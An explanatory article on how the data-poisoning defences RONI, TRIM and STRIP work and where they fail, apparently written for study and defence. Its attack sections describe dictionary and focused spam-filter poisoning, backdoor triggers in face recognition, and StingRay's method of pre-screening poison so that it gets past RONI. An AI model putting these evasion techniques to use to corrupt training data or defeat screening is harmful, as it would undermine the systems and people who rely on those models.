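# Three defences against data poisoning: how RONI, STRIP and TRIM work and where they fail

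## What is data poisoning, and at what point does each defence act?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match a collection of examples, the training set, as closely as possible. An example usually pairs an input, such as an email or a photograph, with the correct answer, called its label. Anyone who can add or alter examples can therefore influence how the trained model behaves. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and disguises an input so that the trained model gives the wrong output.

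*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) categorised more than 70 defences for computer vision alone. RONI, TRIM and STRIP are three often-cited defences, each designed for a different task. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) for email spam filtering. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation) for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

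### How poisoned examples get in

Many organisations lack the time and money to collect and label data under controlled conditions, so they use data from outside. Spam filters show how little access an attacker needs. If an organisation retrains its filter every week on the mail its staff receive, anyone who can send them mail can supply training data. Nelson and colleagues considered different ways of retraining the filter. If it retrains on all mail, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If staff label the mail by hand, the messages are still included, correctly labelled as spam. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies, which is harder but may be possible.

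Attackers can also submit material to online platforms such as VirusTotal, which security companies use to learn to recognise threats. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of personalised medicine, where a model might learn from readings sent in by many patients' devices. Someone who controls a few of the devices can send false readings, and the resulting model then guides the treatment of a large group. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, recount how extremists uploaded photographs of wheeled ovens under an antisemitic tag to poison Google's image search, and how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with users, picked up offensive statements from them.

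Sometimes the outsider also does some or all of the training. In federated learning, many participants jointly train one shared model by sending in updates. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), even one compromised participant can bias the result. A company without the hardware to train a large model may also hire someone else to do it. If the contractor is the attacker, the customer receives a finished model and never sees the examples used to train it.

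### The three aims

An availability attack makes a model perform worse on inputs in general. For example, an attacker could swap the labels on some of the pictures used to train a classifier to tell dogs from parrots. This shifts the model's boundary between the two classes, so it misclassifies new photographs of both animals more often. Many papers call these attacks "indiscriminate".

A targeted attack changes a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a deliberately trivial example. A spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine distinct words, so a filter that records which words occur but ignores their order cannot tell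 the messages apart. If the filter retrains on the harmless message as legitimate before the campaign begins, it will tend to let the sales pitch through as well.

A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns any input containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chooses, the target class. Gao and colleagues describe a face-recognition system in which the trigger is a pair of black-rimmed glasses. The attacker adds training photographs of various people wearing the glasses, all labelled with the name of one person who has high-level access. The trained system then identifies anyone wearing those glasses as that person. It still recognises everyone correctly without the glasses, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must plant the rule and later present the trigger, which gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack.

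The vocabulary has changed, which can confuse readers of the older papers. Barreno and colleagues used two independent scales. "Availability" meant that the system blocked harmless inputs and "integrity" that it let harmful ones through, while "targeted" and "indiscriminate" described how many inputs the attacker cared about. Blocking a single email from a competitor was thus a targeted availability attack. A year later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) widened availability to include errors of either kind, if there are enough to make the system effectively unusable. The 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate categories, so blocking the competitor's email is now classed only as a targeted attack.

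### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence can only be judged against a threat model, because an attacker with total control of the training data could teach the trained model almost anything. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), keeps these headings and adds the type of system and the stage of its life at which the attack happens.

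The usual measure of an attacker's control over the training data is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. With n clean and p poisoned examples, it is p/(n + p). Jagielski and colleagues also use the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, α = p/n, which is easy to confuse with the poisoning rate. For 1,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples, α is 0.25 and the poisoning rate is 250/1,250, or 20%. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work seldom used poisoning rates above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can realistically control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets in a network.

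Control over labels matters as much as the number of poisoned examples. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs as they were. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct, so a person checking the data finds nothing wrong. The spammer's message about watches is an example, since it really is harmless. With images, the attacker can add faint noise to a photograph of a parrot until the model's internal representation of it nearly matches that of one particular dog. The photograph still plainly shows a parrot and is labelled as one, but after training on it, the model takes that dog for a parrot. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers both attacks in one scheme, with one limit on changes to the inputs and another on changes to the labels. Setting the input limit to zero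 gives label flipping, and setting the label limit to zero gives clean-label poisoning.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features (the measured properties that describe each input), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do gives the defender a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker knows less. As Jagielski and colleagues define the term, the attacker lacks the training set and the trained parameters but still knows the features and the algorithm. The attacker can then gather a substitute data set, train a stand-in model on it and design the poison against that model. Cinà and colleagues found in 2022 that most black-box poisoning attacks transferred poison from a stand-in model in this way, while few queried the real model.

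Much of this fits into one optimisation problem, which recurs throughout the literature:

$$\max_{D_p} \; W(D', \theta^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ that minimise the loss L, a measure of error, on the clean data D_tr and the poisoned examples D_p together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses D_p so that the trained model does as badly as possible on untainted data D′, as measured by W. W covers all of D′ in an availability attack, but only the inputs the attacker cares about in a targeted one. A black-box attacker solves the same problem with the substitute data in place of D_tr.

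D′ is often a validation set, a group of examples that the developer keeps out of training to measure the model's errors. Attackers use such a set to design their poison, while defenders use one to detect damage. An availability attack should raise the model's errors on a clean validation set, but a well-made backdoor should not, because the set doesn't contain the trigger that activates it.

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows which defence is in use. A white-box attacker is usually assumed to know the data, algorithm and parameters, but not necessarily the defence, so testing against a white-box attacker doesn't always mean testing against an adaptive one. In their 2024 article, Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on attackers not knowing the defence, and they regard the scarcity of adaptive tests as one of the main gaps in what researchers know about poisoning defences.

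### Where the three defences stand

A defender can step in before training, during it or after it. Cinà and colleagues' 2022 survey divides these options further into six families, and the three defences fall into separate ones: RONI cleans the training data, TRIM makes the training procedure itself more robust, and STRIP filters the inputs that reach a finished model. (The other families inspect a model for signs of tampering, repair it, or reconstruct its trigger.)

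RONI acts earliest. It takes one candidate example at a time, trains small models with and without it, and rejects the example if including it leads to markedly more mistakes on a validation set. The defender then trains the final model on the remaining examples, without having to change the model itself. The defender needs some mail they already trust, both to train the small models and to use as the validation set.

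TRIM filters the data during training, with no separate screening stage. It fits a regression to part of the training set, selects the points that the fit predicts best, refits on those, and repeats until the result settles. It therefore needs no clean reference data, but the defender must specify how many points to leave out. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) gives the number to keep as N/(1 + α), where N is the total number of points and α is the defender's estimate of the ratio of poisoned to clean points. In the example above, this is 1,250/1.25 = 1,000, the number of clean points. A defender who entered the poisoning rate of 0.20 by mistake would keep about 1,042, at least 42 of them poisoned. TRIM also assumes that clean points outnumber poisoned ones (α < 1).

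STRIP acts once the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with a number of clean ones and flags the input if the model's answer hardly varies. It detects the use of a backdoor that has already been planted. A flag lets the operator refuse the input and is strong evidence that somebody has tampered with the model, but STRIP does not remove the backdoor.

| Defence | When it acts | What it was built for | What it needs | What it outputs |
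|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Before training | Spam filters that retrain on incoming mail, against messages that make the filter worse | Labelled candidate examples; a small trusted training sample; validation data; a limit on acceptable harm | Accept or reject, for each candidate |
| TRIM | During training | Linear regression, against availability attacks | The whole training set, with a clean majority; an estimate of the poisoned share | A fitted regression model |
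| STRIP | After training, on each new input | Image classifiers, against backdoors whose trigger works on any input | A trained classifier that returns class probabilities; some clean inputs; a tolerated rate of false alarms | A flag for each input: clean or triggered |

The needs column also shows who can use which defence. A customer who hired an outside trainer cannot run RONI or TRIM on examples that the trainer never handed over. Gao and colleagues had this customer in mind when they set out their threat model. The attacker has full access to the training data and the model and chooses the trigger's pattern, size and position, while the defender has only the delivered model and a small collection of clean inputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) classes STRIP as a post-training defence and describes all such defences as needing white-box access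 to the model, but STRIP needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to each class.

STRIP can also work earlier in the sequence if the defender holds the training set. Gao and colleagues mention offline analysis only briefly, but the procedure does not require new inputs. The defender can pass every stored example through the trained classifier, discard those that STRIP flags, and train again on the remainder. STRIP then screens training data, as RONI does, but the defender must first train a full model on the poisoned set.

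## How does RONI decide which training examples to reject?

RONI grew out of an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate, then sorts new mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". Nelson and colleagues showed that a spammer could make it useless with a "dictionary attack". The spammer sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Legitimate mail then starts to land in the spam or unsure folder. Once enough of it is misfiled, the user switches the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements reach the inbox.

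### Why a message full of ordinary words ruins the filter

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). The raw score is

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where s_w is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word w, and h_w is the same share for the legitimate emails. If the training set is half spam, P(w) is simply the share of emails containing w that are spam.

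A word that has occurred only once would get a score of exactly 0 or 1 on very thin evidence, so SpamBayes pulls every score towards a neutral 0.5. With the default settings, which Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, lists, the adjusted score is

$$f(w)=\frac{0.5+N(w)\,P(w)}{1+N(w)}$$

where N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word. To judge a new email, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them into one score for the message. By default, a message scoring 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is unsure.

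Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "heron" occurs in ten of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. Its score is 0.5/11, or about 0.05, so the word is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. If an attacker adds 101 dictionary emails, all containing "heron" and all labelled as spam, the score rises to 0.90. The same attack barely changes the score of a common word. If "meeting" occurs in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, its score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35.

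Rare words are therefore the weak spot. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but Huang and colleagues point out that most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who shifts the scores of nearly all of them affects most mail. SpamBayes also scores each word separately, so adding another word to an attack email doesn't weaken the effect of the words already there.

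Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on emails from a public collection built around the archive of the energy company Enron. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words, including slang and common misspellings, in posts on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. An "optimal" version simulated an email containing every possible word. The Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack emails were added to 10,000 others, a poisoning rate of 1%. In Nelson's later runs at the same rate, the figures were 96% for the optimal attack, 37% for Usenet and 18% for the English dictionary.

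The 1% is somewhat misleading because the attack emails are very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the emails built from the English dictionary contained seven times as many words as all the other training mail together. Nelson gives two reasons why refusing to train on very long emails falls short. Fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in the test collection had more than 5,000 words or other tokens, but the collection's creators had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer. An attacker can also spread the dictionary over more and shorter emails. A well-chosen word list needs fewer words. The 25,000 most frequent Usenet words did about as much damage as the whole English dictionary, with 19% of legitimate mail misclassified.

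Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poison in the training set and adjusting the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam to compensate. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even with 1% of the training set poisoned, the filter labelled almost all spam as unsure. RONI instead keeps attack emails out of training, identifying them by how much they harm the filter's performance.

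### The procedure

For each email that the filter might train on (the candidate), the 2008 version of RONI works as follows:

1. Draw a training set of 20 emails and a validation set of 50 at random from the existing training mail. In the experiments, half the emails were spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and a second filter on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the validation set and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
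4. Do this five times, with a new draw each time, and average the five differences.
5. Reject the candidate if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

Write Q for the candidate, T_i and V_i for the training and validation sets of the i-th draw, and E(T, V) for the number of mistakes on V by a filter trained on T. The candidate's negative impact is then

$$I(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[E(T_i\cup\{Q\},\,V_i)-E(T_i,\,V_i)\Big]$$

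and RONI rejects Q if I(Q) > τ, where τ is the threshold.

A defender can run RONI without knowing how an attacker builds the emails, because the calculation does not depend on what the candidate contains. RONI does not count the candidate's words or compare it with known attacks.

The tiny training sets make the damage from a single email visible, and may also save computing time. One more email changes almost nothing in a set of 10,000, but the candidate makes up almost 5% of a set of 21, several times the poisoning rate that ruined the full filter.

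In a training set of ten spam and ten legitimate emails, a word that occurs in one legitimate email and no spam has a score of 0.25. If the candidate is a dictionary email containing that word, adding it raises the score to 0.48, and the filter stops counting the word as evidence. A word that occurs in none of the 20 emails rises from the neutral 0.5 to 0.75, so it now counts towards spam. Twenty emails cover only a small part of anyone's vocabulary, so many words in the validation mail occur in just one legitimate training email or in none of the 20. A dictionary email changes the scores of tens of thousands of words at once because it contains far more words than an ordinary spam email.

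### The 2008 test and the choice of threshold

Nelson and colleagues ran RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, testing each variant 15 times. For each email, they measured how many fewer legitimate validation emails the filter classified correctly after training on it. The drop averaged at least 6.8 for every dictionary email and was never more than 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between those figures rejects every attack email and none of the ordinary spam.

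The least harmful attack email made the filter lose an average of 6.8 legitimate emails over five draws, roughly 27% of the 25 or so in each 50-email validation set. The most harmful ordinary email made it lose an average of 4.4, or roughly 18%. Halfway between these averages is a threshold of 5.6. Suppose a candidate makes the filter lose 7, 5, 8, 6 and 9 legitimate emails in the five draws. The average is 7.0, so RONI rejects it. If another candidate's losses are 3, 6, 2, 5 and 4, the average is 4.0 and RONI keeps it. Averaging matters with samples this small, since the draw with 6 losses would have put that candidate over the threshold by itself.

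The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is encouraging but not very wide. An ordinary spam email could make a filter lose almost a fifth of its legitimate mail, because a filter trained on only 20 emails is unstable, so RONI has to pick out the attack against a good deal of noise. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and there are several reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. They found the gap in the same emails that they used to report the result, so the test does not show how well a threshold fixed in advance would work on new mail. Even a method with a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 120 tries. All 120 harmless candidates were spam, so the test did not measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail. RONI also succeeded only against dictionary attacks. It could not distinguish ordinary mail from the emails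 of a focused attack, which aims to block one particular future message.

The procedure Nelson and colleagues describe counts all mistakes, but the figures they report cover only legitimate mail. A dictionary email makes the filter more likely to label any email as spam, including actual spam. If RONI counts all mistakes, the improvement on spam offsets part of the damage to legitimate mail, and the attack looks milder than it is.

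### A threshold that adjusts to the mail

Later work extended both the attacks and the defence. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that gets spam into the inbox, which Nelson's dissertation calls pseudospam. As the dissertation explains, the attacker sends emails that combine the headers of a planned spam campaign with harmless text from sources such as newspapers or books. Some users will label these emails as legitimate, and the filter then learns to treat the headers as a sign of legitimate email. At a poisoning rate of 1%, SpamBayes misclassified more than 80% of the campaign's spam, compared with about 10% without the attack. Nelson reports no test of RONI against this attack.

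The 2008 version of RONI does not specify how to set τ for a different inbox or different sample sizes. A figure such as 5.6 lost emails is meaningful only within the experiment that produced it. The main change to RONI came in the 2010 journal paper by Barreno and colleagues, in which the defender measures how much ordinary emails shift the filter and then rejects candidates that do unusual harm compared with those emails. Nelson credits a preliminary version of RONI to the 2008 master's thesis of Udam Saini, one of his co-authors.

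They started with an inbox of about 1,000 emails and set aside 25 spam and 25 legitimate ones as a calibration set. From the remaining 950 they drew three pairs of sets, each with 100 emails for training and 100 for validation. They then put every calibration email through the same test as a candidate, training with and without it and recording the change in correct classifications. This gave them a typical change (the median) and a measure of how widely the changes varied (the standard deviation). A candidate fails if

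$$\Delta_H(Q)<m_H-3\sigma_H \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_S(Q)<m_S-3\sigma_S$$

Here Δ_H(Q) is the average change in the number of legitimate emails that the filter classifies correctly after training on Q, and m_H and σ_H are the median and standard deviation of that change over the calibration set. The terms with S are the same quantities for spam. If the median change for legitimate emails is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the limit is a loss of 4.5 emails. Because the two counts are separate, an improvement on spam can no longer offset damage to legitimate mail.

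In the larger training sets, each candidate stood out less because it made up about 1% of the set instead of 5%. One dictionary email among 100 others was still enough for RONI to detect, because the attack had ruined the full filter at about the same poisoning rate. RONI rejected every dictionary email of every kind, and each lay more than five standard deviations from the median.

Barreno and colleagues then compared the full filter's accuracy with and without RONI. They poisoned inboxes of about 1,000 emails at a rate of 1%.

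| Training mail | Legitimate mail classified correctly, without RONI | With RONI | Spam classified correctly, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% | 100% | 87% |

The results with RONI are the same in every row because it removed all the attack emails, so the filter trained on the same mail each time. In the row without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of spam, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell by two percentage points. Most of the newly misclassified legitimate mail went to the unsure folder, but a user still has to look there for it. Performance on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary emails make the filter less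 accurate, perhaps because they happen to resemble attacks.

If the changes followed a bell curve, fewer than 0.3% of harmless emails would fail either test at a threshold of three standard deviations. The real rate was about ten times that. Some of the excess may come from estimating the spread from only 50 calibration emails, but it also suggests that a few ordinary emails move a small filter much further than a bell curve would predict. A defender who needs a particular false rejection rate would do better to measure it on trusted mail than to calculate it from the number of standard deviations.

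### What it costs to run

RONI tests candidates one at a time, so the work grows with every email. With the 2008 settings, each candidate requires training the filter ten times, five with the candidate and five without, so 10,000 candidates require 100,000 trainings. If the defender uses the same five pairs of sets for every candidate, the five filters without a candidate need training only once, and the total falls to 50,005.

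Each training is very small, but 50,000 of them on 21 emails each process about a million emails, roughly a hundred times as many as one ordinary training on all 10,000. Each filter must also classify 50 validation emails, which adds 2.5 million classifications. This estimate is consistent with the results of Barreno and colleagues, whose version increased training time about a hundredfold. They had not optimised it, and they note that the tests can run in parallel because each candidate's result is independent of the others.

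SpamBayes allows a further reduction in computation. It learns by counting words, and Nelson notes that it produces the same model whether it trains on all the mail at once or on one email at a time. A defender can therefore keep the five small filters, add the candidate's words to the counts, run the validation emails, and subtract the words again. Most of the remaining computation is classification. Models that learn by repeatedly adjusting their parameters generally do not allow a defender to undo training on one example exactly, and even one training run may take a lot of computation, so faster estimates of a single example's influence are useful for these models.

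A filter retrains to keep up with new kinds of spam, and Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may also slow this down. The first examples of a new campaign can look unlike any earlier spam and share much of their wording with legitimate mail. Training on them may well cause some extra mistakes on the validation set, which contains only older mail. RONI would then reject correctly labelled examples that the filter needs. Barreno and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also left open whether RONI is worth using in practice, which they expected to depend on the user's computing resources and risk of attack. There were possible signs of such attacks by 2010. Nelson reproduces emails that his colleagues had received, some of them packed with unrelated rare words and at least one with no advertisement, and he thought they might be attempts at poisoning. He had not seen enough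 of them to affect a large commercial filter.

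## Which poisoned examples does RONI let through?

RONI catches dictionary emails because each one alone causes extra mistakes on emails the defender already has. An attacker can get past RONI by targeting an input unlike anything in the validation set, or by spreading the damage over many examples that each do very little. RONI also becomes less reliable if its comparison data already contains poison.

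### An attack on one future email

The focused attack, which Nelson and colleagues tested in 2008, is meant to block one legitimate email that has not arrived yet. For example, a contractor might want to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. Once the customer labels these messages as spam and the filter retrains, the bid ends up in the spam folder.

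The attack can succeed when the attacker guesses only some of the target email's words. Nelson and colleagues used an inbox of 5,000 emails and 20 randomly chosen targets, and varied the share of each target's words that the attacker guessed correctly. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails (a poisoning rate of about 2%) and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

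RONI missed these attack emails. Nelson and colleagues explain that a focused attack targets a future email, so its effects may not be visible in the existing training mail. Suppose the rival company is called Halvorsen, and none of the emails in RONI's small training and validation sets contains that name. Training on the contractor's spam raises the name's score. The higher score counts against Halvorsen's bid but doesn't affect any validation email, so RONI finds no extra mistakes.

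The 2010 version of RONI, with its calibrated threshold, did only slightly better. In inboxes of about 1,000 emails poisoned at a rate of 1%, it rejected 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. A better-informed attacker uses more words that also occur in other legitimate emails, which probably makes the damage easier to detect. The attack itself was far more effective in these smaller inboxes than in the 2008 test, and RONI rescued only a minority of the targets:

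| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as legitimate, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

An inbox of this size contains about ten attack emails, so rejecting a quarter of them still leaves seven or eight.

A larger validation set would not help much unless it contained something similar to the target. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested a targeted attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It compared training with no poison, 0.5% poison and 5% poison. Validation accuracy rose at the same rate in all three cases and levelled off at about 80%, but the attack succeeded almost every time at 5% and some of the time at 0.5%. This comparison gave the defender a better chance of detecting the attack than RONI does,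 because it measured the effect of all the poison at once. If all the poison together does not change validation accuracy, no threshold on the effect of a single example will reveal the attack.

### Many examples that each do a little

Testing one example at a time creates a further problem, even if the defender knows which input the attacker is targeting. Consider a malware detector that adds up the evidence about an app and flags the app if the total is above zero. The attacker's malicious app has a total of 2.0. Each poisoned example lowers this total by 0.03, but lowers the totals of the validation apps, which have little in common with the malicious one, by at most 0.002. No validation app has a total within 0.3 of zero.

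One poisoned example lowers the malicious app's total from 2.0 to 1.97, so the detector still flags it, and every validation result stays the same. After 100 poisoned examples, the total is −1.0 and the detector lets the app through. The validation apps' totals have moved by at most 0.2, too little to change their results. Effects in real models rarely add up this neatly, but 100 examples together can still get an app past the detector when none of them does so alone.

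RONI's small training sets magnify each example's effect, which helps somewhat. If the effects are ten times larger, one poisoned example lowers the malicious app's total by 0.3, still far too little to change its classification, but if they are 100 times larger, one example is enough. However, a detector trained on so little data may be too inaccurate for the comparison to be informative. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing many training runs and for not specifying how to choose the subsets, which affects both how much poison a method finds and how many honest examples it flags.

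Spreading the damage across many poisoned emails also works for availability attacks. Suppose each poisoned email causes the filter to misclassify one in every 1,000 emails, and different poisoned emails affect different messages. A hundred of them would cause the filter to misclassify 10% of the mail. But when RONI tests any one of them, a validation set of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no affected email, and all five of RONI's draws have a 78% chance of containing none. If one draw contains one affected email, the average loss is 0.2 emails, which is below the threshold of 5.6 in the earlier example.

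The defender cannot simply lower the threshold to 0.2, because harmless emails also change some results. Suppose a candidate turns 2.5% of all results from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a true net loss of 0.5%. Over RONI's 250 validation results, the expected loss is 1.25 emails, but the standard deviation is about 3.4, so many harmless candidates would show a larger loss by chance. The defender would need about 16,000 independent validation results to put a loss of this size three standard deviations from zero. RONI also did poorly on regression data when Jagielski and colleagues tested it against their own attacks.

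### StingRay

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduced StingRay, a clean-label targeted attack designed to exploit these weaknesses. StingRay starts with examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants the target to receive. It adds a few of the target's features to each example, varying which ones it adds. Together, the poisoned examples cause the model to associate the target's features with the wrong label.

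The attacker then runs a version of RONI's own test on each poisoned example before using it. The attacker trains classifiers on small samples to estimate the example's negative impact, and discards the example if the impact exceeds a limit. To keep the whole set inconspicuous as well, the attacker separately measures whether the poisoned examples together reduce the model's general performance.

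Suciu and colleagues attacked four systems:

- An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.
- Drebin, a malware detector for Android, with a data set of 123,453 apps.
- A system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and public databases.
- A system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, using signs such as badly configured servers.

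They tested the attack against a version of RONI that works without a clean validation set, because they considered it unrealistic to assume that the defender has one. This version goes through the training data several times, tolerating less harm each time. The results therefore do not show exactly how the 2010 version, with a trusted inbox, would have performed.

### A version of RONI that knows the target

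Suciu and colleagues also built a stronger variant, target-aware RONI or tRONI. It replaces the validation set with the one input that the model misclassified. For each training example, tRONI works as follows:

1. Draw several small training sets from the data, leaving out examples already rejected. Use only sets that produce a classifier which gets the target right.
2. Add the example to each set and train the classifiers again.
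3. Measure what share of the new classifiers misclassify the target, and reject the example if the share exceeds a threshold.
4. After testing all the examples, lower the threshold and test the remaining ones again.

Suppose the defender uses 20 small sets and thresholds of 50% and then 25%. An example that makes six of the 20 classifiers (30%) misclassify the target passes the first round and fails the second. With 10,000 training examples, the two rounds would require training up to 400,000 classifiers just on the sets with a candidate added. Suciu and colleagues ran neither version of RONI on the image classifier because each round would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks.

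The bigger drawback of tRONI is that the defender must know which input the model misclassified and what the right answer was. That is possible after a malicious app has infected someone's phone and an analyst has traced the cause. But a customer who never learns that Halvorsen's bid went to the spam folder has no target to give tRONI. Even when the defender finds out, the attack has already succeeded at least once. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) lists RONI as a defence against availability attacks only. It lists tRONI as a defence against targeted attacks, but one that requires knowledge of the targets.

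The table gives results for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. "Performance kept" compares the poisoned model with the original, using accuracy for the image classifier and the F1 score for the others. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| System | Poisoned examples, on average | Attacks that succeeded | Performance kept | Successful attacks RONI reversed | Successful attacks tRONI reversed |
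|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | 97% | Not run | Not run |
| Malware detector | 77 | 50% | 99% | 0% | 15% |
| Exploit predictor | 7 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Breach predictor | 18 | 34% | 98% | Timed out | 20% |

RONI reversed none of the attacks, but this result covers only two systems and only the runs that finished. On the malware detector, RONI often failed to build working small classifiers, so Suciu and colleagues could compare the defences on only 97 successful attacks.

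tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, but it reduced the predictor's performance to 67% of its original level. Suciu and colleagues attribute tRONI's partial success to the small number of poisoned examples and to limits on what the attacker could change, both of which made each example's effect larger. The attacker could post misleading tweets about a vulnerability but could not edit its entry in a public database. On the breach predictor, the attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario but only 5% when the attacker controlled fewer features. On this evidence, restricting what outsiders can alter protected the systems better than either version of RONI did.

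In a further experiment on the malware detector, Suciu and colleagues grouped poisoned examples by their estimated negative impact. Both defences missed most of the low-impact examples, although tRONI found more than RONI did. Lowering the threshold caught more poisoned examples but also rejected more clean ones. The attacker could respond by reducing the impact of each example further, but would then need more examples. Most of the failed attacks on the malware detector ended because the attacker reached the limit of 425 poisoned apps, about 0.5% of the training set, so RONI may still be useful against an attacker who can insert only a few examples.

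Later research has tried to remove the need to know the target in advance. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) estimates how strongly each training example influenced a prediction, and uses the estimates to find both the target and the poison. In tests on a film-review classifier, with 50 poisoned examples per attack, its best variant perfectly separated the poison from the clean data in all but one trial.

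Tests of RONI itself from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but newer defences have also struggled with targeted attacks. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) attacked malware detectors that take their training labels from antivirus software. With labels from 13 antivirus products and no defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average. A few defences reduced this rate in particular cases, but most defended detectors remained almost as vulnerable as undefended ones.

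### When the comparison data is poisoned

If 1% of the existing training mail is poisoned, about 18% of the 20-email training sets and 40% of the 50-email validation sets drawn by the 2008 version of RONI contain at least one attack email.

A dictionary email already in the small training set partly hides the effect of the next one. A word that occurs in no other training email then starts with a spam score of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the candidate raises it only to 0.83. The filter was already making many of the mistakes that RONI would otherwise have attributed to the candidate. Attack emails in the validation set can also hide damage. They are labelled "spam", so a filter that learns from another attack email may classify them more accurately, which offsets some of the damage to legitimate mail. If the attacker can also get wrong labels into the validation set, honest examples may appear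 harmful and poisoned ones helpful.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) measured how such contamination affects five other defences that rely on trusted data. One detector found 99.95% of the poisoned images when its 100 reference images were all clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned. MW-Net, which uses trusted examples to weight each training example, declined more gradually. When 20 of its 100 trusted examples had wrong labels, the final model's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, compared with 70% without any defence. RONI may behave more like MW-Net, since one bad email in a validation set can change the difference in mistakes by at most one. Poison in RONI's small training sets could do more damage.

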